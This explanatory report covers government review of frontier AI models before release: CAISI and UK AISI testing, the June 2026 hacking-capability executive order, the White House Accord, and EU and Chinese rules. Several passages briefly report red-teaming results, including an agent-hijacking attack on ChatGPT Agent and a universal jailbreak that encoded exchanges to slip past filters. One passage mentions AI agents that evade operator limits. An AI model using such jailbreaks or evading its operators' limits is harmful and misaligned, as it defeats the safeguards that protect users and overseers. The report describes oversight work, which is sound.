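# Government review of AI models before release: how it works and what it changes

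## What government review before release means, and how it began

Government review of AI models before release means that government specialists test a new model, or discuss its launch with the developer, before outside users can get it. Review is voluntary in the United States and Britain, so a developer that declines breaks no law. Two government bodies do the testing. The American one, part of the Commerce Department, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026, and has been called CAISSI since. The British one is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. Both focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time.

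### A typical case

In the autumn of 2024 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, gave the American and British institutes limited-time access to an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Engineers, scientists and subject specialists at both institutes tested the model and reported their findings to Anthropic, which released it on 22 October. Four weeks later the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses the American institute, published a summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

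This kind of testing, done before the developer gives outside users access, is called pre-deployment evaluation. Part of it measures what the model can do in fields where its help could be dangerous. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, those fields were biology, hacking and software development, including the development of AI software. The institutes asked the model questions with known answers and had scientists probe it by hand. They also tested it as an agent, meaning a model that uses software tools to work step by step towards a goal. They compared its performance with that of the previous Sonnet and two OpenAI models to see how much was new.

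The rest of the testing covers safeguards, which are the developer's protections against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on requests and answers, and account monitoring. Testers act as attackers, a practice called red teaming, and look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. A developer can often fix a weak filter before the launch date, but removing a capability from a finished model is harder, so a worrying capability result raises the question of who should have the model at all.

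Reviewers usually have little time to test a model before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described three depths of testing, a scheme the institute called an ideal still in progress. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Tests that add manual work take one to two weeks. The deepest tests, with full expert red teaming and sometimes trials on human volunteers, can take several weeks, and the institute would start them only if shallower tests turned up something surprising. Two weeks of access to a model therefore leaves little time for the deepest tests.

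After receiving the findings, the company decides what to do. It may release the model to everyone at once or choose a staged release, in which a small group gets access first and more people get it later. It normally publishes a system card alongside the model, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, for instance, covers hacking tasks, help with dangerous weapons and the model's behaviour in extreme situations, and identifies the few tests that outside organisations ran with access before release.

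Neither institute approves models for sale. The UK AI Safety Institute says in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) that it "is not a regulator", does not aim to designate any system as safe, and takes no responsibility for a developer's release decision. The law firm Steptoe notes in *National Security and the AI Action Plan* that the American centre also has no rule-making power.

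### Four things that go by the name of review

News reports use the word "review" for at least four kinds of dealings between a developer and a government, which give the government very different amounts of power.

Notification means that the developer gives the government information. The clearest American example is President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), issued on 30 October, which required companies training very large models to report their plans and their own test results to the Commerce Department. The reporting section gave officials no right to run the models themselves, and it did not require companies to wait for an answer.

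Testing means that government staff get the model and try it out, as they did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Consultation covers the timing of a launch, its first users and its protections. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 seems to be an example. The model went only to selected American organisations after a US government review, according to Ticong (2026) in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Ticong gives the order of events but not what officials asked for.

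Approval means that release is unlawful until the government agrees. For example, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has approved it. For AI models, this is usually called licensing, and neither CAISI nor UK AISI has ever had the power to grant or refuse a licence.

One launch can involve several of these at once. Only approval by itself gives the government a veto. Notification, testing and consultation change a launch if the developer changes its mind as a result, or if officials can act under another law.

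### From the White House commitments to the end of 2025

The arrangements began as voluntary commitments that leading American developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made to the White House in July 2023. The commitments included testing by outside experts before release.

Britain was the first to build an institution around such a promise. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised ahead of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 to give the new UK AI Security Institute their latest models before release. By early February 2024, the institute was reporting that pre-deployment tests had begun. It didn't have the staff to test every model, so it chose them by estimated risk, based on the computing power used in training and how widely the developer expected to make the model available.

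The American order came two days before the summit opened, and it took a different road. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president powers over industry for the sake of national defence, and it told the Secretary of Commerce to impose a reporting duty within 90 days. Companies had to report:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the process against intruders;
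- who held the model weights (the numbers that determine a model's outputs) and how the holders guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, including tests on biological weapons, on the discovery of software flaws and on whether a model could copy itself.

Until Commerce set its own criteria, the reporting duty covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Because these thresholds measured size, officials could tell which companies had to report before anyone had tested the model. The order also defined the models of concern by their underlying capabilities, so a model counted even if its developer had added safeguards.

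By the end of 2023, the United States had a reporting requirement but no agreed way to test models, while Britain had a voluntary testing arrangement. On 29 August 2024, NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing* announced memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that set up access to major new models before and after public release. The U.S. institute would also suggest safety improvements to the companies, working closely with its British partner. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the agreements as non-binding.

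President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the federal reporting duty. AGORA, a database of AI policy texts, now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI (2023) as defunct. *America's AI Action Plan*, a briefing by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the revocation as part of a wider rescission of executive actions that Trump considered overly cautious. The memoranda, which rested on the companies' consent, not the reporting duty, stayed in place, and both companies continued working with the American testers through the year.

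On 3 June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce dropped "safety" from the institute's name and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The institute's tasks changed less than the tone did. CAISI would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests for national-security risks, focusing on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems and argue abroad against rules that burdened American companies.

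The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) confirmed the role in July. It recommended that CAISI evaluate frontier systems for national-security risks "in partnership with frontier AI developers". According to the plan, American models were ahead, so any dangers they contained showed what foreign adversaries would soon have. This reasoning had little to do with consumer protection, and it makes a test worth running even if the launch doesn't change, because the government learns what to expect from adversaries.

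Britain also kept testing voluntary. In October 2025 a member of Parliament asked the government to assess the effect of making pre-deployment tests compulsory. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that UK AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers and had tested over 30 since November 2023, as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, when NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* announced further agreements. Both totals include tests done before and after release, so they don't show how many launches a government could have influenced.

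### What would count as an effect

A release decision is the developer's choice of whether to make a model available, when, to whom and with what safeguards. Review has an effect on that decision if it leads to at least one of four outcomes, all of which an outsider can in principle observe:

- a changed date, so that the model comes out later or earlier than the developer had planned;
- a narrower set of users, for example selected organisations in place of the general public;
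- changed safeguards at launch, such as a stronger filter or closer monitoring of accounts;
- no release.

This test is deliberately narrow because it covers only effects on release. Review can have other real benefits without any of the four happening. For example, a government may learn a great deal from a model or help improve the science of testing.

The timing of a review also matters. On 12 September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both described their work with the two governments. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. The testers combined these holes with a technique for hijacking the agent. The resulting attack worked about half the time and could have let an intruder take over the computer session and impersonate the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the holes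 within one business day. CAISI had early access but did its red teaming on the released system, so its findings made the product safer but came too late to affect the decision to release it.

OpenAI's work with UK AISI is harder to classify. Starting in May 2025, the British team attacked the company's protections against biological misuse, OpenAI strengthened them, and the team attacked again. The two groups met roughly weekly. The work continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI describes the work as continuous and not tied to any one launch, and does not say when it made the fixes. Some presumably reached users on launch day, and others later.

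### Why a cause is hard to show

Suppose a company plans to launch a model in June, government testers get it in May, and the launch is delayed until July. The testers may have found a problem, the company's own staff may have found it first, or the company may have run short of computing power. Nobody can know what the review changed, because the same launch can't be observed without it.

Other testing nearly always runs alongside government review. OpenAI reports more than 5,000 hours of work on its biological safeguards across three testing campaigns, in addition to help from other outside partners. Some of the vulnerabilities that UK AISI found would probably have been discovered anyway, but probably not all, because the British team had access that ordinary attackers lack, including to prototypes of the safeguards and the reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models.

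Developers may release reviewed models more cautiously than unreviewed ones even if the reviews do nothing, because a large jump in a model's hacking ability is a reason both for its developer to restrict access and for a government to test it. UK AISI chose models by expected risk from the start. Comparisons can also understate the effect of reviews. A developer that expects government testers may strengthen its filters before they arrive, and their report will then show few changes resulting from the tests.

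Confidentiality makes these problems worse. UK AISI keeps its methods secret so that developers cannot prepare for the tests, and it publishes only some of its results. It withheld its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though that case was unusually open. Ticong, citing a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, writes that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in 2026. The public got no explanation for the refusal.

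The remaining evidence is mostly the companies' own accounts, and they choose which ones to publish. The most useful accounts name a particular finding and the change that followed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) comes close. The two institutes tested several versions of the filters that guard against jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before those models launched. Government testers devised a universal jailbreak, one method that works for many harmful requests, by encoding the exchange so that the filters missed it. Anthropic says it rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards in response, rather than just patching the vulnerability. This is about as direct a link between a government finding and a change in safeguards as the public evidence from this period provides. But Anthropic also says that vulnerabilities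 were found both before and after deployment, and it does not say whether this one was found before or after a launch.

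## The voluntary process in the United States, step by step

An American developer can voluntarily submit an unreleased model to the federal government in two ways. It can give the model to CAISI under a testing agreement like those that Anthropic and OpenAI first signed in 2024. It can also ask to use the newer procedure that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026, in Executive Order 14409, for models with strong hacking abilities. Different agencies run the two procedures and look for different dangers, and only the executive order addresses who should get a model first.

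### Testing under the CAISI agreements

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match its new instructions from the Commerce Secretary and the AI Action Plan. According to NIST, the agreements let government staff evaluate models before public release, assess them again afterward and carry out other research.

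Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weaker safeguards than the public version will have, or with none. If a model refuses to write an attack program, testers can't tell whether it could have written one. Without the refusals, they can see what the model could do for an attacker who got past them. This test can't show how safe the finished product is, so testers also have to attack the protected version.

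Evaluators from other agencies may join CAISI's tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), an interagency group of national-security experts, regularly gives feedback. The agreements also support testing in classified settings. A serious test of whether a model can help build a weapon may contain weapons secrets, which officials can't share freely with a company. A developer with no security-cleared staff may therefore get a test's conclusion without the evidence behind it. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a briefing by the law firm Skadden, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) advise developers to think about clearances before they enter the classified evaluations that the June order set up.

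CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST does not say why those models were unreleased, so their status does not show that the testing held them back. A developer may keep a model to itself because it is unfinished or too expensive to run, or because it prefers to sell a later one.

NIST's statement sets no minimum period of access, no score at which a model counts as dangerous and no consequence for a bad result. The stated purposes include "driving voluntary product improvements" and giving the government a clear picture of AI capabilities and the international competition. NIST also calls CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later, the president gave the leading roles in the new procedure to other agencies.

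### Section 3 of the June order, clause by clause

The order responded mainly to the hacking risk from frontier models, which had become able to find long-overlooked flaws in important software. In April, Anthropic had announced that it would give its new model, Mythos, to selected partners first so that they could strengthen their defences, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Section 3 of the order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, turns much the same idea into a government procedure.

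The Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense) and the Department of Homeland Security had 60 days to build the procedure. The Department of War acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects military networks. Homeland Security acts through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian systems. The Secretary of Commerce, acting through the director of NIST, is only one of the officials the three departments must consult, and the order doesn't mention CAISI.

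**Clause (a)** requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set a threshold. A model that passes that threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The wording leaves some doubt about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model, though the procedure makes little sense unless someone does both.

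Unlike the computing threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, this one doesn't let a company know whether its model is covered until somebody has run a secret test. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company isn't guaranteed to see the detailed results. The order assigns the testing to the agencies, although a White House fact sheet issued the same day, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, says industry "may assess their models" against the benchmark, which suggests that companies could run it themselves.

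Clause (a) also covers only hacking. A model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order, and only CAISI's agreements would provide for testing it.

The agencies must design a "voluntary framework" through which developers "would be able to" do three things. The first, in clause (b)(i), is to find out from the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. The developer starts this process, and nothing in the section requires it to do so.

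**Clause (b)(ii)** would let a developer give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as a trusted partner. The access comes with conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and the use of the company's intellectual property. These conditions protect the developer, because a finished frontier model is very valuable to a competitor or a foreign intelligence service.

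Under **clause (b)(iii)**, the developer and the government would jointly choose the organisations that get the model early. The stated purposes are to promote "secure innovation" and to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 indicates which organisations officials may have in mind. It directs Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to coordinate efforts to find software flaws and distribute repairs.

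The clause on jointly choosing the first users affects a release decision more directly than any other in the section, because that list is part of the launch. The order doesn't say what happens if the two sides disagree about whom to include.

Under clause (c), nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The clause covers development, publication, release and distribution, so it applies to developers that publish their model weights as well as those that sell access.

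This gives developers only limited protection. The clause limits only what section 3 authorises. It doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law, and section 5 of the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers unchanged. The government used such powers that same month when it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that a party could enforce in court against the government. If officials kept a model for 40 days, the developer couldn't sue under the order to get it back, though it might have a claim under a separate confidentiality agreement.

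Section 3 has no clause on what happens after a bad result. It doesn't require the developer to fix anything, officials to recommend a delay, or either side to publish the test results.

### When the 30 days begin and end

Many accounts of the order describe the 30 days as a waiting period before the public launch. In August, CBS News described the program as sharing models before they reach the public, with access "for up to 30 days before release". *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, uses the phrase "30 days before deployment" in its opening, although its detailed summary gives the clause correctly. Levi and colleagues describe access before the developer releases the model "more broadly".

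Under the order, the period ends when the trusted partners are due to get the model. The public gets it later, and the order sets no limit on the delay. A public launch could come weeks or months after day 31.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer ten days and still be acting within clause (b)(ii). But the maximum applies only to models that are already "covered". Somebody has to run the benchmark on a model to find out whether it is covered, and this presumably requires access too. The order doesn't specify whether that time counts towards the 30 days, so the government could have access to a model for longer than that without exceeding the limit.

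### An invented model, from first question to public launch

Suppose a company called Alder decides to take Alder 3, a model it is training, through the whole procedure in early 2027. Only the 30-day maximum in this timetable comes from the order. The two weeks for the benchmark and the six weeks for the partners are assumptions.

| Date | What happens | Where Alder may decline |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Alder asks the government whether Alder 3 is a covered frontier model and lets officials run the classified benchmark. | It need not ask, and the order gives officials no power to demand the model. |
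| 25 January | The NSA director designates Alder 3 as covered. | Alder may stop here. The designation creates no duty under the order. |
| 1 February | Government testers get access for the full 30 days. | Alder may refuse access or offer a shorter period. |
| During February | Alder and officials agree on a list of partners: a power company, a bank and the maker of a web browser. | Alder may reject a name, or draw up its own list. |
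| 3 March | The partners get Alder 3. | Alder may skip this stage, or go ahead although officials want more time. |
| 3 March to 14 April | The partners use the model to find flaws in their own software and repair them. | Alder may end this stage whenever it likes. |
| 14 April | Alder releases the model to the public. | It needs no permission, and it may ignore a request to wait. |

The process takes 93 days from the first question to the public launch, and the order's time limit covers 30 of them.

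How much of this counts as delay depends on what Alder would have done otherwise. If its own staff needed all of February for final tests, the government's access caused no delay. If the model was ready for partners on 1 February, the government's access delayed the release to them by 30 days. If Alder had planned to skip the partners and launch to everyone on 1 February, the procedure delayed the public release by 72 days and also changed who got the model first. An outsider couldn't tell these cases apart from the dates in the table alone, so a company's earlier plans are valuable evidence.

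Alder can say no at every step without violating the order, but refusing may put it at a disadvantage. Levi and colleagues note that the order contains no penalty for staying out, but they think a company that does so may be less likely to win government contracts, get early access to federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner itself. Morrison Foerster says that a developer that takes part early may help shape the group of trusted partners and build credibility with the national-security agencies. These are lawyers' predictions, made before anyone had used the procedure.

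An early case suggests that a government request alone can change a model's release date and first users. On 26 June, while officials were still writing the framework, OpenAI said it was delaying the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though the order did not require it to agree. It would start with a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* reports that the company called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on the order's framework. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

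### From the May draft to the signed order

Trump was due to sign an earlier version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, compared that draft with the signed text and found two notable differences, both in section 3.

The signed order allows the government up to 30 days with a covered model before trusted partners get it. The draft allowed up to 90, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. With government access starting on 1 February, Alder's partner release would have fallen on 15 February under the 14-day limit and as late as 2 May under the draft.

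The choice also affects what testers can do. A 14-day limit would probably have ruled out the most thorough tests, which the British institute estimates can take several weeks. Thirty days leaves room for them if the testers start at once and the developer's system works on the first day. The 90-day version would have allowed time to test, wait for fixes and test again. Reviewers need that second round to find out whether a fix worked, and under the signed order it may have to happen after the partners already have the model.

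The other difference is that the signed order has the lead agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce, through the NIST director, whereas the draft had them consult the NIST director directly. This gives a cabinet member a formal role in the process but doesn't change what a developer has to do.

Sean Cooksey, a managing director at BGR and former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the cut from 90 days to 30 a "minor win" for the technology industry and its allies. He thought the rest was substantially the same as before, and the industry still fears that a voluntary system will later become compulsory. His reading fits the signed text. The June order gives the government less time with a model, but officials still have a say over a launch because they define which models are covered and expect to help choose the partners.

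### The framework that nobody outside has read

The order required the framework and the benchmark by 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final and that industry representatives would come to discuss it the next day, but gave no details. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, adds that officials said they had met the deadline and that the tests measure offensive hacking ability.

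Some of the secrecy comes from the order, which classified the benchmark. If the test tasks were public, a developer could train a model to do well or badly on them, and an attacker could learn what officials consider dangerous. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is not. The White House hasn't made it public, however. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, notes that the White House also didn't say when companies would begin to use the framework.

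OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft, according to Constantin. Most others had no such chance. By 9 September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish the text. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview had largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and run. Unlike a company that sells access, which can widen it step by step and cut it off if something goes wrong, a developer that publishes model weights can't recall them. A partner stage would be its last chance to act on a finding, so it would have good reason to want the rules in advance.

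The text was still unpublished when CBS News (2026) reported on it on 10 September, and there has been no report of its publication since. There is also no public account of a developer taking a model through the finished framework, from the first question to the choice of partners. The GPT-5.6 case predates the finished framework by more than a month. Companies may have used the framework confidentially since August, but outsiders cannot check.

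It isn't clear how long officials may take to decide whether a model is covered, whether a model that has been through CAISI's tests also has to go through the NSA's, or what happens when a developer wants a partner that officials distrust. The framework may contain all the answers, but the order is still the only official text of the procedure available to the public.

### The White House Accord

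On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for artificial intelligence, and another order signed that day directed federal agencies to adopt it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists others who attended the meeting but did not sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI.

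The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative outlet, quotes the text at length. Each company promises four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems;
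- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing from outside;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

None of these layers involves testing by the government. The Accord doesn't guarantee officials access to a model or tie the audit to a launch date. The controls apply "during training and deployment", so an auditor could in principle find a problem before release, but a company could also launch first and have its controls audited afterwards. The Accord is less strict on timing than the commitments Biden obtained in 2023, which included outside testing before release.

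The external auditor comes closest to a review. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and work out standards among themselves. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, writes that the companies also committed to embedding outside experts in their development process, with the power to raise the alarm. That would be a real addition, because such experts would see a model long before its launch. But the Accord's published text mentions only an auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls, so the claim must come from another source.

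*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes the Accord as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, away from government scrutiny and towards what the president called self-policing. According to the briefing, the Accord says only that "over time" it may make sense to turn the steps into law. The Accord doesn't withdraw the June order, though, and a developer could follow both.

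The Accord got its first dates on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December. By then they are also to announce a process for internal controls that keep models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have the board committee review compliance by the same date. These dates make the promises easier to check, since an outsider can see in January whether a company has named an auditor. The dates apply to a company's controls in general, and companies don't have to delay a model's release until the controls are in place.

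### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, on 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also belong to it, according to Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*. Bessent's department is one of the three that had to design the August framework.

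The Force's first task is to produce a report within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. The report is to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what role the federal government should play in overseeing AI. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), the group will also review how agencies learn of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and suggest how the government could respond better, including with its existing powers. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) mentions outreach to consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

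The Force's remit does not include testing models or approving launches, and its review of breach reporting deals mostly with what happens after something has gone wrong. Its recommendations could still affect review before release, since it can propose that the government strengthen, replace or keep the June procedure. Clayton's statements don't suggest that he favours a stronger one. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that he has rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and thinks existing consumer-protection and product-liability law can deal with harms from AI. Those laws mostly apply after a product has hurt someone. He has also compared the task with aviation, where he said the country promoted the industry and safety at the same time. The work may continue after the Force's first report, because the charter allows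 for an extension or a transfer elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

A smaller step in October applied earlier in a model's development. CAISI, by then renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), issued ten voluntary practices with the NSA and CISA for incidents during the training and evaluation of models. They address AI agents that act without instruction and get around the limits set by their operators. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the recommended steps include shutting down the unwanted behaviour, confirming that it is contained before the agents resume work, and notifying the government. A developer that followed this advice would tell officials about a serious incident before the model's release, even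 if it had never asked for a designation or signed a testing agreement. Officials would have no new power to stop the release. The centre that would help them judge such a report had no permanent director in November. That month, Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press account that officials there were being asked to report informally to the White House.

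## Laws and bills that impose duties before release

The European Union, China and several American states already impose legal duties on developers. In China, a company needs the authorities' consent before it opens a chatbot or similar service to the public. The EU and the states require developers to assess their models and disclose information, but don't require approval to launch. The United States has no comprehensive federal law on frontier models, but a bill introduced in November would require developers to give the most powerful ones to the NSA before release.

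| | EU AI Act | China's generative AI rules | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | American AI Security Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Status** | In force, with Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 | In force since August 2023 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Main duties start on 1 January 2027 | Introduced on 10 November 2026 |
| **What triggers the duty** | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Offering the public a service that could influence opinion | Training above 10^26 operations, with extra duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue | Being a large frontier developer | First release or substantial modification of a "covered" model |
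| **What the developer hands over** | A notice, a risk report and, on request, documents and access | A security assessment, data sources, filter lists and test questions | A public report and summaries of internal risk assessments | Registration details, a public report and incident reports | The model, plus details of its training, safety tests and launch plans |
| **Who tests** | The developer and outside evaluators; the Commission may also test | The developer or a hired assessor, then officials | The developer | The developer | The NSA |
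| **Deadline** | Notice within two weeks of crossing the threshold; risk report normally by launch | Before public launch, with no time limit for officials | Report at or before launch | Report at or before launch; incidents within 72 hours | 30 days, with a possible 30 more |
| **Can officials stop a release?** | Not by withholding approval, but they can restrict or withdraw a model | Yes | No | No | Generally yes, until the developer adopts the NSA's recommendations |
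| **Penalty** | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Warnings, corrections or suspension, plus penalties under other laws | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | None reported |
| **What is published** | A summary of training data and, where needed, of the risk report | Lists of approved services | Safety framework and model report | Safety framework and model report | No publication duty reported |

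### The EU can withdraw a model but doesn't approve it

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that offers a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models cover those with "systemic risk", whose capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the main threshold in President Biden's 2023 order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate models below this threshold. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can argue that it doesn't pose systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

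The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets the threshold or the developer learns that it will. Companies plan the computing for a large training run well in advance, so the notice may arrive months before the model is finished, when officials do not yet know what it can do.

The company must then evaluate the model, including with adversarial tests, and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It must also keep technical documentation and provide it on request to the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises these models.

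The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must write a Model Report that describes the model, sets out the risk assessment and safeguards, includes reports from outside evaluators and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable.

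The company must normally get this report to the AI Office no later than the day the model goes on sale. The code allows a delay of up to 15 business days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends a shorter interim report straight away. For a model launched on Monday, 1 March 2027, the full report could arrive as late as 22 March.

Writing the report may still change a launch, because the company has to justify its decision before going ahead. But the code doesn't guarantee officials time to read the justification and object, so a developer that wants their opinion in advance has to send them material early.

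The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can first demand documents and information. If those don't settle whether a company complies, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do it. The evaluators may get access to the model through the developer's programming interface or, if necessary, to the source code. If there is a serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can require the company to reduce the risk. It can also require the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

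A company that refuses access or ignores such a measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. This is a much stronger incentive than any American state penalty. It works best against companies that sell access to a model, since nobody can recall published weights.

The AI Act's enforcement powers are too new to have much of a record, and the better-documented delays to AI launches in Europe came from other laws. In June 2023, for example, Google postponed the European launch of its chatbot Bard after Ireland's data protection regulator said it had received too little information about privacy. Google launched Bard there in July, after giving users more information and more control over their data. The regulator had no general power to license chatbots, but its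 power to enforce privacy law after the launch was enough to delay the launch and change the safeguards. The Commission now has a similar kind of influence over frontier models, with greater powers to test them.

### China approves services before they open to the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. The duty they impose depends on the type of service, not the size of the model. The duty applies to services offered to the public in mainland China that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes most general chatbots. A company that only develops a model, or uses it internally, is exempt from this duty.

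The company first assesses the service's security itself or hires someone to do it. Under a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024, the company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, including content that undermines state power, discrimination and the infringement of other people's rights. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse. It may refuse no more than 5% of another set that it ought to answer, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot avoid every sensitive subject.

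The company then files the assessment with the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. The filing also covers the training data sources, the keywords the service blocks and the test questions. Provincial officials check the material, may try the service themselves and pass the case to the national office. Successful applicants get a filing number, and the regulator publishes lists of services with one.

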